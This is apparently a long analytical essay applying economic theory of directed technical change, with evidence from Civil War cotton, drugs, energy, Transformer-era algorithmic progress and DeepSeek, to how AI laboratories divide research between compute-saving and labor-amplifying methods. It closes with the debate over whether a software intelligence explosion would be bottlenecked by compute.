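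State dependence also makes it easier to explain the pay of American graduates. Their relative pay can end above its starting point if σ is greater than 2−δ, whereas without state dependence σ must be greater than 2. With σ = 1.4, δ would have to be above 0.6 to meet this condition and below about 0.71 for stability. That range is narrow, and Acemoglu notes that δ is hard to measure. A value measured for the whole economy would also not necessarily apply to methods for AI research.

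### How firm the boundary at σ = 1 is

As on Kennedy's frontier, the direction can change if one kind of method is easier to find than the other. In the tenfold case with σ = 0.5, labor-amplifying methods would have to be ten times as easy to find to be equally attractive. With σ at about 0.83, they would have to be only 1.6 times as easy to find. The elasticity is therefore a good guide to direction only when it is far from one.

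An abundance of researchers may also change how hard it is to discover new methods. In the model, research uses either the final product or a separate group of scientists. An AI laboratory, by contrast, looks for new methods with the same researchers and chips it uses for the rest of its research. If labor-amplifying methods take mostly thought and coding, while compute-saving methods require many trial runs, a tenfold rise in research labor makes labor-amplifying methods relatively easier to find. This would favor labor-amplifying work at any value of σ.

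Even when the rule gives the right direction, it doesn't determine how much the laboratory gains from inventing at all. Acemoglu (2010) studies this question in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* The historian H. J. Habakkuk had argued in 1962 that technology advanced faster in nineteenth-century America than in Britain because scarce American labor gave employers more reason to replace workers with machines. Acemoglu points out that scarce labor also leaves fewer workers to use a new technology and lowers profits for the firms that would adopt it.

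Acemoglu shows that scarce labor encourages technical advances that reduce what one more worker adds to output, which he calls "strongly labor saving", and discourages those that increase it, which he calls "strongly labor complementary". The same test works for any input. Under a Cobb-Douglas production function with fixed exponents, where σ is one, an advance always raises what one more worker adds, so scarce labor always discourages it.

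The laboratory example shows how this differs from the question of direction. With σ = 0.5, a tenfold increase in research labor makes a one percent improvement in compute add 3.3 times as much research output as before. A one percent improvement in labor adds only a third as much as before, since the laboratory already has more labor than its chips can support. With σ = 2, both improvements add more output than before, 2.1 times as much for compute and 6.6 times as much for labor.

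Suppose the laboratory keeps the same research labor but loses nine-tenths of its chips. The ratio of labor to compute is the same as in the tenfold case, so the direction of research is too, but all the amounts are one-tenth as large. At σ = 0.5, a one percent improvement in compute is worth a third as much as before the loss, whereas in the tenfold case its value rose to 3.3 times the original. In both cases the laboratory would choose compute-saving methods over labor-amplifying ones, but gaining researchers gives it more reason than before to develop compute-saving methods, while losing chips gives it less.

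These calculations assume that doubling research labor and compute doubles research output. Acemoglu also considers production with a third, fixed input, such as land, so that doubling the first two multiplies output by only 2^γ, with γ below one. If 1−γ is greater than 1/σ, extra labor reduces the value of improving the other input. For example, in a laboratory limited by something other than researchers and chips, with γ = 0.5 and σ = 3, more research labor would make compute-saving methods less valuable in absolute terms. This can't happen when research labor and compute are complements, because the condition requires σ to be above one.

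Scarcity may also lead a firm to choose a different technology without making the firm better off. Acemoglu shows that in a competitive economy where each firm chooses its own technology and no other firm benefits from that choice, small changes in technology cannot raise net output (output minus the cost of the technology) at the original quantities of inputs. If they could, firms would already have made them. American machinery that was worthwhile where labor was scarce would have reduced net output in Britain, where labor was not scarce. A laboratory that plans its own research well is in a similar position. Compute-saving methods can reduce the damage from a loss of chips, but if they would have been more valuable to the laboratory than its other projects before the loss, it should have developed them then. The conclusion changes if other laboratories can copy the methods, because the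 laboratory that develops them does not count the benefits to the others.

The rule's most important assumption is that every invention multiplies the quantity of one input. Many inventions instead move a task from one input to another, as when a machine takes over work that people used to do. In Acemoglu's model of such machines, which builds on work by Joseph Zeira, firms give each task to whichever input does it more cheaply. When wages rise relative to the cost of machines, firms transfer more tasks to machines, whatever the elasticity of substitution between the tasks.

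Acemoglu gives a numerical example in which an inventor chooses what proportion of the work a technology shifts to capital. With a labor supply of 1/64, the wage is 4 and the technology shifts three-quarters of the work. If the government sets a minimum wage of 5, employment falls to 1/125 and the proportion rises to four-fifths. In this example, expensive labor leads to more use of machines even though the elasticity between labor and capital is 1.5. Under the 2002 rule, inventors would favor the abundant input at that elasticity.

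AI laboratories can also make inventions of this kind. For example, a method for rejecting a training recipe by mathematical analysis instead of a trial run moves a task from chips to research labor. This changes the weights in the production function rather than A_L or A_K. Extra research labor makes chips relatively more expensive at any value of σ, at least until new methods arrive. A laboratory with many AI researchers would therefore have reason to look for such methods even if σ were above one.

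## Tests in cotton, medicines and energy

In Acemoglu's model, inventors favor the abundant input when σ is above one and the scarce input when it is below one. Testing this requires a change in supply that technology did not cause, an estimate of σ, and a record of what inventors worked on. The American Civil War of 1861 to 1865 caused such a change in the British cotton industry. In 1860 Britain bought 77 percent of its raw cotton from the American South and 17 percent from India. The Union Navy then blockaded Southern ports, and by 1862 Indian cotton made up 74 percent of imports. In *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, Hanlon (2015) examined how inventors and cotton prices responded.

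### Machines for Indian cotton

Indian cotton was hard to prepare for spinning. Its small seeds clung to the fibers, and the saw gins that worked well on American cotton cut the fibers while removing the seeds. Shippers pressed the cotton tightly for the long voyage, and middlemen added dirt or salt water to make it heavier. Three kinds of machine dealt with these problems. Gins remove the seeds, openers and scutchers loosen and clean the fibers, and carding machines take out much of the remaining dirt.

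Hanlon counted British patent applications from 1855 to 1876 in these three categories and 19 others covering machinery for preparing and spinning cotton. The three categories accounted for 4 to 6 percent of the patents before the war and more than 15 percent during it, peaking in 1863. By 1867 their share was back at 6 percent. Relative to the other 19 categories, patents in the three roughly tripled during the war. Gin patents rose more than fivefold, patents for removing dirt during carding almost threefold, and patents for openers and scutchers by a little over 80 percent.

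With so few categories, chance could have produced a large difference. Hanlon therefore calculated the wartime change for all 1,540 possible groups of three categories, and almost none showed such a large rise. A stricter statistical method gave a 4.4 percent probability of such a result if the war had had no effect.

Patents whose owners paid to renew them after three years rose almost fourfold in the three categories, although this estimate is less precise. Counting only renewed patents should exclude many of the useless inventions that a count of all patents can include. Dobson & Barlow, a large maker of textile machinery, had apparently sold no gins before the war and then produced four gin designs in about four years. Its customers also ordered alterations to at least 1,085 existing carding machines.

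Hanlon also made rough estimates of waste. Mills lost 22 percent of the weight of Indian cotton in 1862, but only 15.5 to 17.9 percent between 1866 and 1868. For other cotton, most of it American, the loss was 9.6 percent at first and about 10 percent later. By this measure, inventors had reduced waste of the abundant Indian cotton but not of the scarce cotton from elsewhere.

The cost-share rule predicts this direction without an estimate of σ. Between 1860 and 1862, the quantity of Indian cotton relative to American cotton rose at least twelvefold, while its relative price fell only about 14 percent. Relative spending on Indian cotton therefore rose more than tenfold, which means the market-size effect was much stronger than the price effect.

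### The fall and recovery of the relative price

The relative price of Indian cotton was lowest in early 1862. It began to recover that October, and from 1863 to 1873 it stayed near or above its pre-war average, although Indian cotton was still much more plentiful relative to American cotton than before the war.

Brazilian and Egyptian cotton had also become relatively plentiful, but each had supplied only about 3 percent of British imports in 1860, too little to attract inventors. Their relative prices mostly stayed low. In 1863 the relative price of Indian cotton was about 28 percent higher than if it had moved with theirs.

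Hanlon interprets the recovery as support for the strong version of Acemoglu's result, in which new technology fully offsets the fall in an abundant input's relative price or raises that price above its starting level. In the basic model, the price rises above its starting level only if σ is greater than 2.

The estimates of σ do not settle whether it was. The economist Douglas Irwin had earlier estimated σ at 1.96, with a margin of error that included values below one. Hanlon made his own estimates using American weather between 1837 and 1860. A long growing season increased the American crop and made Indian cotton relatively scarce, for reasons unrelated to technology. Relative prices changed so little in response that his estimates ranged from about 13 to 55, and the lower limits of their confidence intervals were all above 5. However, each estimate used only 24 annual observations.

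Neither set of estimates fits all the price movements. If σ had been 1.96, a twelvefold rise in relative quantity would have cut the relative price by about 72 percent before new machines arrived, but the actual fall was about 14 percent. If σ had been 13, doubling the relative quantity would eventually have multiplied the relative price by about 2,000 in the basic model, and nothing close to that happened. Timing may explain part of the mismatch. Cotton keeps for up to a year, so merchants who expected better machines could bid up the price of Indian cotton before mills had them, and the war ended before technology could adjust fully. The patent evidence is consistent with a σ above one but gives little indication of how far above.

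Hanlon acknowledges another possible explanation, learning by doing. Machine makers may have improved gins and carding equipment because they were building and altering so many of them, without comparing the value of different inventions. An AI laboratory could likewise improve its tools for coordinating agents simply because it runs many agents.

### Drugs for an aging population

In the cotton industry, the price effect and the market-size effect operated together. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, measured the market-size effect on its own, using medicines. They used changes in the American population, rather than sales, to measure the market that attracts inventors, because a good new drug itself increases sales. As a population ages, more people need the drugs that older people take, whether or not anyone has invented better ones.

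In a January 2004 draft, Acemoglu and Linn estimated that a 1 percent larger potential market led to about 5 percent more new non-generic drugs. An earlier version gave 4 to 6 percent for all new drugs, including generics, which are copies of existing drugs. The published article also reports a large effect on new molecular entities, which are drugs with an active ingredient new to the market, so companies were doing more than copying or adjusting what they already sold. The results generally held when Acemoglu and Linn allowed for earlier trends and for changes in the technology of drug research.

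The elasticity of substitution between inputs, σ, plays no role in this study because no input to production became more abundant. When the number of older patients grows, demand for their drugs rises without the fall in price that a growing number of graduates causes in Acemoglu's model, so only the market-size effect operates. The result confirms that inventors respond to a larger market. But drug companies would have responded in the same direction whatever the value of σ, so the result cannot show which of the two effects is stronger.

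The response may also be limited to work that is close to a finished product. In 2006 Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people, began to cover prescription drugs through Part D, which changed the size of the market for drugs. In *Market Size and Research*, Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021) used this change to study the biomedical research on which future drugs depend. They found no causal relationship between market size and this research over the following decade.

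### Energy after 1973

Energy is a case in which σ is well below one. In *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity* (2019), Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson studied fossil energy in the United States from 1949 onward, treating capital and labor as one combined input and fossil energy as the other. The *Journal of Political Economy* published a version of the study in 2021.

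Energy's share of the value of output was about 3 percent in 1949, and it later closely followed the price of energy. The share equals the price times the amount of energy used per unit of output, so if it moves in step with the price, firms must be using nearly the same amount per unit in the short run.

Hassler and colleagues did not count inventions. They calculated the multiplier on energy, A_E, that would make a constant-elasticity production function fit each year's data:

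A_E = (Y/E) × (s_E/γ)^(σ/(σ−1)),

where Y is output, E is the amount of fossil energy used, s_E is energy's share and γ is a constant. They first set σ at 0.02. At that value the second term hardly matters, since doubling the energy share lowers A_E by only 1.4 percent, and A_E is almost the same thing as output per unit of energy. At a σ of 0.5, doubling the share would halve A_E for a given Y/E. The calculation would then imply that American energy technology got much worse whenever oil prices jumped and recovered when they fell, which is hard to believe.

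With σ at 0.02, A_E grew by 0.1 percent a year from 1949 to 1973 and by 2.54 percent a year from 1973, the year of the first oil shock, to 2009. At the later rate, the energy needed for a given amount of output falls by about 60 percent over 36 years. Progress on capital and labor slowed while progress on energy accelerated. When σ is below one, Acemoglu's model predicts a shift in this direction, toward the input that has become expensive.

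They then estimated σ in a full model of directed technical change and obtained 0.05 with one statistical method and 0.005 with another. These values support the first calculation, but it still isn't an independent test because σ and A_E both come from the same data on output, energy and prices. If σ were higher, firms replacing energy with capital and labor would explain more of the fall in energy use after 1973, and invention would explain less.

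The economy may also have needed less energy because it was moving from manufacturing to services. When Hassler and colleagues repeated the calculation for manufacturing alone, energy-saving progress still accelerated after the oil shocks, though less sharply. David Popp's 2002 study of American patents, which they cite, provides more direct evidence. He estimated that a 10 percent rise in energy prices eventually leads to about 3.5 percent more energy patents.

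Their model also gives a slope for the innovation possibility frontier. At the long-run position, slowing progress on capital and labor by 0.1 percentage points a year allows about 1.4 points more progress on energy. As in the model of Drandakis and Phelps, this slope determines the final shares. Energy's share settles at about 7 percent, but this figure is uncertain, since an estimate based on slower movements in the data gives about 14 percent. If technology did not respond to scarcity, the share would rise to 100 percent. Hassler and colleagues assume a fixed total amount of research, so more progress on energy must come at the expense of progress on capital and labor. The slowdown in the 1970s may also have had other causes.

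### What carries over to an AI laboratory

| Industry | Estimates of σ | How economists obtained σ | Evidence on direction | Where innovation went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 1.96 (Irwin), 13 to 55 (from weather) | From prices and quantities before the war | Observed in patents | Toward abundant Indian cotton |
| Medicines | None | Not needed to measure market size alone | Observed in new drugs | Toward growing markets |
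| Energy | 0.005 to 0.05 | Together with energy-saving progress | Inferred from output, energy use and prices | Toward expensive energy |

The cotton study is the closest to a complete test because its estimates of σ do not depend on the patents, but it covers only a σ above one. The evidence for a σ below one comes from the energy study, where the direction of innovation is inferred. Together, the two studies make it reasonable to expect research in an AI laboratory to follow the rule, but neither provides a value of σ that the laboratory could use. Two varieties of cotton do the same job, so spinners could replace one with the other. Research labor and compute do different jobs, as machines and fuel do, but labor can sometimes replace compute when a researcher works out the result of an experiment without running it.

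The energy study also shows that short-run and long-run estimates of σ can differ greatly. Within a year, firms can hardly replace energy at all. But in a simple version of Hassler and colleagues' model, once firms have had time to choose their technology, output follows a Cobb-Douglas function, as if σ were one. Likewise, an estimate for AI research from many years of data could be close to one even if, at any given moment, adding researchers without adding chips would help a laboratory very little.

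A laboratory can probably adjust faster than a factory. In Casey's (2017) model, each machine needs a fixed amount of energy, and inventors can lower that requirement only in the next generation of machines. Energy use per unit of output therefore falls only as firms replace their equipment. Many compute-saving methods are software, so a laboratory can use them in its next experiment on the chips it already has. The cotton industry adjusted in both ways. Patents for carding machines rose earliest in the war, and were often for parts that mills could add to existing equipment. Gin patents peaked only in 1863 and 1864, because many were for entirely new machines and British firms had little experience making them.

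Patents are much less useful as evidence about AI laboratories. British inventors had to describe their machines publicly to obtain protection, and the Patent Office sorted the descriptions into 146 categories. An AI laboratory can keep its methods secret, so an outsider repeating Hanlon's test would need the laboratory's internal project records, sorted by kind, from before and after a large increase in research labor.

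The cotton and drug results are also averages over many competing inventors. If one machine maker misjudged the market for gins, others could still supply them. In a laboratory, a few managers direct all the research. They can move thousands of AI researchers to a new problem within days, but a mistake about the value of chip time affects the whole program. So one laboratory may depart from the rule for some time even if the rule describes the industry well.

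More research labor could give an AI laboratory more compute-saving and more labor-amplifying methods at the same time, whereas more Indian cotton did not give Britain more engineers. A rise in the number of compute-saving methods would therefore be weak evidence of a price effect by itself, and an observer would have to look at how the ratio of compute-saving to labor-amplifying methods changed.

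## The direction of AI research while compute was growing, 2012 to 2024

AI laboratories have already been through one large change in the ratio of compute to researchers. People did nearly all of the research until about 2025, and compute grew faster than the number of people in the years with usable staff figures. This is the reverse of the tenfold case, but the same theory applies.

The longest record of training compute, the computation that goes into training a model, is Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*. Staff figures are patchier. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates, one by Epoch AI and one by Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

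| What grew | Factor per year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of notable models | 4.1 | 2010 to May 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Training compute of models in the top ten at release | 5.3 overall, about 4.2 after 2018 | 2010 to May 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Training compute of the largest language models | about 5 | mid-2020 to May 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Staff of frontier laboratories | 2 to 3 | 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues |
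| Staff of Anthropic and OpenAI | 2 to 3 | 2022 to 2024 | Whitfill and Wu, cited by Cunningham and colleagues |

The staff figures include people who do no research, and they vary by source. The LessWrong post *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* puts staff growth at 2-fold a year for OpenAI, 2.4-fold for Anthropic and 1.4-fold for DeepMind. Epoch AI's head counts give 1.7-fold for OpenAI and 3-fold for Anthropic. The compute and staff series overlap only from 2022, so the evidence that compute outgrew staff is best for the last years of the period.

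### What the two effects predict when compute is abundant

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and staff grows 2.5-fold, compute per researcher rises 1.8-fold a year, or almost sixfold in three years. Research labor becomes the scarce input, so the price effect favors methods that make researchers more productive, such as better programming tools, while the market-size effect favors methods that save compute.

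Three years of this growth divide the value of a one percent improvement in compute, relative to the same improvement in labor, by about six if σ is 0.5, and multiply it by about 2.4 if σ is 2. The years of growing compute should therefore have produced mostly labor-amplifying methods if the inputs were complements and mostly compute-saving ones if they were substitutes, provided both kinds were equally easy to find.

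This calculation treats an hour of chip time as equally useful whatever the size of the models. Most of a laboratory's research compute goes into experiments. In 2024 OpenAI spent about 10 percent of its research and development compute on final training runs, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Suppose researchers can judge a new method only in a run nearly as large as the one they plan. If compute for experiments and compute for final runs both grow 4.5-fold, the laboratory can run no more experiments than before, but it has 2.5 times as many people wanting to run them. Measured in large experiments per researcher, compute became scarcer in these years. Whitfill and Wu get very different estimates of σ depending on which unit of compute they use.

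### What happens when researchers retrain older designs

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much compute individual innovations save. They removed one innovation from a small modern Transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), retrained the model, and recorded how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text.

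None of the innovations the researchers removed had cut the compute needed for training by as much as a factor of four. A few had roughly halved it, including Adam, a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters during training, but most had saved much less. Reversing four innovations at once, to get something close to the original Transformer of 2017, increased the compute needed by a factor of 1.3, rather than the 3.4 expected from multiplying their separate savings. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Testing innovations one at a time therefore exaggerates their total effect.

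An earlier study by Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In small models, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a reduction of less than 100-fold, even after adding estimates from other studies. They then looked for scale-dependent progress, meaning innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run.

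The largest was the change of architecture. Before the Transformer, the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a text one word at a time. A Transformer processes all the words in a passage together during training. An LSTM needed about 6 times as much compute to reach the loss of the smallest Transformers in the study, and 26 times as much to reach the lower loss of somewhat larger ones.

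The gap widens because the loss of each design falls at a different rate as compute increases. Gundlach and colleagues fitted the curve

loss − 1.9 = b × C^(−α),

where C is the compute used in one training run, b is a constant for each design, and 1.9 is the loss that would remain however long the training. They found an α of 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. If both designs reach the same loss, the ratio of their compute requirements is proportional to C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute. The Transformer's advantage therefore becomes about 1.9 times as large with every tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the advantage grows by about half each year, although nobody has invented anything new.

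The other scale-dependent change was a better way to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any additional compute for a larger model. With 100 times the compute, their rule gives 29 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and text should grow about equally, so roughly tenfold each in this example. Their rule is known as Chinchilla, after the model they trained with it.

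Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how much compute this correction saves. The correction saves almost nothing in a run of 10^19 operations. At 10^21, the older rule requires about 1.9 times as much compute for the same result, and at 10^23 about 7 times as much.

### How much of the progress depended on scale

In the first version of the study, the innovations together reduced the compute requirement 6,930-fold by 2023. The two scale-dependent changes reduced it 2,700-fold, and everything else reduced it by a further factor of about 2.6. Because these reductions multiply, economists compare their logarithms, and by that measure the scale-dependent changes account for 89 percent of the total. A revised version lowers the total to 3,360-fold and the scale-dependent part to 1,309-fold, which leaves the scale-dependent share at 88 percent.

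These totals are rough because the test models had at most a few tens of millions of parameters. Nobody has trained an LSTM at frontier scale, so its curve has to be extended from runs of about 10^17 operations to runs more than a million times as large. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent, keeping the measured small-scale results fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the progress in either case.

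The study may also understate how much depends on scale. It counts mixture-of-experts models as a constant twofold saving in compute. These models divide parts of the network into many "experts" and send each piece of text through only a few of them, so they use only a small share of their parameters at any moment. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, cites two studies in which the saving grew with compute. One found a 7-fold saving at 10^22 operations, and the other found a 20-fold saving at 10^20.

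Gundlach and colleagues did not test better training data, which may explain part of the gap between their total and Ho's.

The finding implies that much of the past gain in efficiency depended on growth in compute. In the first version's figures, which Forethought uses, the compute requirement fell 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with training runs growing as they did. If the runs had stayed at 10^18 operations, it would have fallen only 155-fold, and most of that would still have come from replacing the LSTM. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady supply of inventions therefore came from the transformer, a 2017 invention that saved more compute as training runs grew.

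### Why researchers found methods suited to large runs

A laboratory with fixed compute could not expect its researchers to repeat this record if such methods are the only kind available. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem in an appendix. Researchers usually describe a model's capabilities as A × T, where A is the quality of its algorithms and T is its training compute. As an extreme alternative, the appendix uses

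capabilities = min(A, T) × T.

A better algorithm now helps only if there is enough compute to use it. With compute (T) fixed at 10, raising algorithm quality (A) from 5 to 10 doubles capabilities from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 100 adds nothing. Without more chips, even a very large increase in research labor would soon stop improving capabilities.

However, the appendix also suggests that researchers may have found large-scale methods because laboratories were increasing their compute. Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons why people don't already know how to design a superintelligent system that would take far more compute to train than they have. Researchers with little compute have no incentive to look for such a design, and they could not check that it worked. If compute stopped growing, researchers might turn to methods that make better use of small runs, as academic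 laboratories already do to some extent.

The first reason is a market-size effect. Suppose one method halves the compute needed for any training run, while another saves nothing at 10^20 operations but, like the Transformer, improves its savings by a factor of 1.9 with each tenfold increase in compute. A laboratory that will always train at 10^20 prefers the first method. A laboratory that starts at 10^20 but grows its runs 4.5-fold a year will reach 10^23 in less than five years. The second method will then reduce the compute needed almost sevenfold, so this laboratory may prefer it even though it saves nothing today.

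This is a choice between two compute-saving methods, whereas Acemoglu's model concerns the choice between improving compute and improving labor. The study of past innovations cannot show which way that choice went, because it includes only methods that reduce compute. Programming libraries and software for managing many experiments also improved in these years, but they save researchers' time, so the study does not include them. Hanlon could compare gins and cleaning machines with other machinery, but a list of only compute-saving methods does not allow a similar comparison.

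### Other explanations for the same record

Laboratories might have ended up with large-scale methods regardless of what they were looking for, because they keep what works in their largest models. Forethought cites a study of data filtering, the removal of low-quality text before training. Filtering helped in small runs, but with enough compute, keeping all the text worked better. A frontier laboratory would have no reason to use such a filter in its largest model, so a historian who looked only at frontier models would miss it.

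Large runs may also make good methods easier to recognize. A new method usually has to beat an older one that researchers have spent years adjusting. Poor settings can hide a 10 percent saving in compute, but almost any version of a method that saves 99 percent will win. Forethought points out that even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale. On this view, more compute would have led to more large-scale discoveries even if nobody had changed what they were looking for.

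The Chinchilla correction fits this explanation well. Later studies found that Kaplan's team reached the wrong rule partly because its models were small, and the two rules perform almost equally at 10^19 operations. The correction also fits the market-size explanation, because it can be worth much more to a laboratory about to spend a large sum on a single run than to one that trains only small models.

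The Transformer is weaker evidence that researchers were preparing for larger runs. According to Forethought, its advantage over the LSTM, extrapolated from the experiments, was about 91-fold in runs of the size used in 2017. Its inventors at Google presented it as a translation model that trained faster than its competitors. They had enough reason to develop it for the training runs of the time.

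Chance is also hard to rule out, because the scale-dependent share comes almost entirely from two discoveries, made by small groups five years apart. If one of them had happened to be useful at every scale, the record would look very different. Hanlon studied hundreds of inventors and a sudden change in supply, whereas the evidence here is two discoveries during steady growth in compute.

Some evidence suggests that researchers can improve small training runs when they have a reason to. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They cite Gundlach's study for slower progress at small scale, about 1.5-fold a year, which would amount to only 17-fold over seven years. The two figures are not directly comparable, because GPT-2 is much larger than Gundlach's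 test models and training time can also fall when chips are faster or better used. But programmers now compete publicly to train small versions of GPT-2 quickly, and this incentive seems to have led to improvements in small runs.

The evidence fits an explanation based on selection and visibility at least as well as one based on market size. If methods for small runs have been neglected for lack of incentive, a laboratory with many AI researchers and few chips may find many of them, but if large runs are needed to recognize the best methods, its researchers may propose good ideas that it cannot test. Forethought concludes that the history could raise or lower an estimate of progress with fixed compute. The history suggests slower progress at any given scale, but also gives less reason to expect future discoveries to resemble past ones.

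### DeepSeek and the effect of scarce chips

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory founded in 2023, offers a comparison because it had few chips in these years. It works under American export controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the H800, which exchanges data with other chips more slowly, until new rules restricted that chip too a year later.

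DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 GPUs. The model size and amount of training text in the company's technical report imply that training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier.

DeepSeek's reports on V3 and its predecessor V2 describe several ways to save compute. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token (37 billion of 671 billion in V3). Both also use DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which compresses the information a Transformer stores about earlier tokens as it generates text. DeepSeek reported that V2 cost 42.5 percent less to train than the company's previous large model and needed 93 percent less memory for this stored information.

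For V3, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which is faster but less precise. In its tests, the loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss in a more precise run. DeepSeek also arranged the training so that chips could exchange data while calculating, a direct response to hardware like the H800, whose slow connections can leave chips idle.

These choices fit the price effect, since DeepSeek had few chips and worked hard to use them efficiently. However, laboratories with many more chips used some of the same methods. Google had published very large mixture-of-experts models in 2021, so scarcity was not necessary for developing them. If the amount of compute saved by such models grows with total compute, a laboratory with growing compute would also want them.

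The comparison is harder because DeepSeek publishes its methods in detail, while its American competitors have kept most of theirs secret since about 2023. Outsiders will therefore see more compute-saving work at DeepSeek even if its competitors do just as much. The training costs in the V3 report also do not include earlier experiments, so they cannot be used to measure how much compute the research required. According to a 2026 study by Denain and Wu that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Chinese companies divide their compute between experiments and final runs in about the same proportions as OpenAI did in 2024. Scarcity of compute does not seem to have made them devote an unusually small share of it to experiments, although the study does not show which methods they were testing.

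DeepSeek did not exist when the first export controls were imposed in October 2022, so even full access to its records would not allow a comparison of its research before and after them. Whitfill and Wu have only two years of data for the company. DeepSeek's research choices may reflect its founders' interests or its engineers' skills as much as the price of chips.

Export controls are useful as evidence because, like the Union blockade of Southern cotton, they changed the supply of an input for reasons that had little to do with what inventors were discovering. With internal project records from several Chinese and American laboratories, a researcher could compare how the mix of projects changed after October 2022. If research labor and compute are complements, the theory predicts that Chinese laboratories moved toward compute-saving projects relative to American ones. If they are substitutes,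 it predicts that Chinese laboratories moved toward projects that make their researchers more productive.

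## The dispute over whether compute and research labor are substitutes, 2025 to 2026

Most direct work on σ for AI research comes from a debate about a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster even with a fixed stock of chips. σ matters to this debate because fixed compute limits the pace of research only when σ is below one.

### How fast unlimited research labor could go

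In 2025, Tom Davidson of Forethought set out the case that researchers at Epoch AI had made against a software intelligence explosion, then gave his reasons for doubting it. The Epoch researchers knew of no good estimate for AI research of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor, so they cited Oberfield and Raval's (2014) estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, they wrote, a software-driven acceleration would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold.

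The argument relies on the constant-elasticity production function. Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of each input and both multipliers at 1, which makes R equal to 1. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as L grows, and the labor term disappears. Only the compute term remains:

ceiling on R = (1−a)^(1/ρ).

With equal weights this is 0.5^(1/ρ), which gives Davidson's ceiling of 2^5 = 32 times the starting pace at ρ = −0.2.

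| ρ | σ | Ceiling with equal weights | Ceiling if compute starts at two-thirds of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.43 | 0.7 | 5 | 2.6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 0 | 1 | none | none |

Davidson rounds the manufacturing figure to ρ = −0.4 and gets a ceiling of about 6. He could not tell how Epoch AI arrived at its ceiling of "less than an order of magnitude", but either ceiling would rule out a very fast explosion.

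He uses equal weights throughout, and the ceiling depends heavily on this choice. The weight 1−a is compute's initial cost share. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) guess that compute makes up 59 to 75 percent of a frontier laboratory's combined spending on compute and researchers. If compute's share is two-thirds, the ceiling for ρ = −0.2 drops from 32 to 7.6.

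With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, a laboratory would need about 14,000 times as much research labor to reach half the ceiling. Ten times the labor makes research 2.8 times as fast, and a thousand times the labor makes it about 10 times as fast. With ρ = 0, those speedups would be 3.2 and 32. By this formula, the two values of ρ already give speedups that differ threefold at a thousand times the labor, although Davidson says the choice between them makes little difference until labor has grown by a factor of about 100,000.

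### Davidson's reasons for expecting a weak bottleneck

Davidson thinks ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which means a σ between 0.83 and 1. Some of his reasons weaken the case for borrowing an estimate from manufacturing without showing whether the true value is higher or lower. For example, economists usually estimate σ where the ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas automation could change the ratio by many orders of magnitude.

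Manufacturing studies also count workers without allowing for workers who become smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one instead of the median one. A sixfold gain exceeds the ceiling of 5 at σ = 0.7. But the survey does not isolate σ, because better researchers may do more work per hour, which raises A_L, and may choose experiments that waste less chip time, which raises A_K. Only the gain from A_L has a ceiling when compute is fixed.

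Another of Davidson's reasons is that estimates of σ over longer periods tend to be closer to one, as in Hassler and colleagues' model of energy use. The economist Charles Jones proposed in 2003 that producers gradually invent processes suited to a new mix of inputs. Davidson expects AI researchers to do this in days or weeks instead of decades. But in the direction of research, this adjustment is itself the price effect, because the laboratory escapes the bottleneck by inventing ways to need fewer chips per researcher. Putting the long-run σ into the production function and then adding compute-saving inventions would count those inventions twice.

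Davidson also argues that research needs experiments rather than compute itself, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. A skeptic can reply that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, which grow as fast as the laboratory's compute. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

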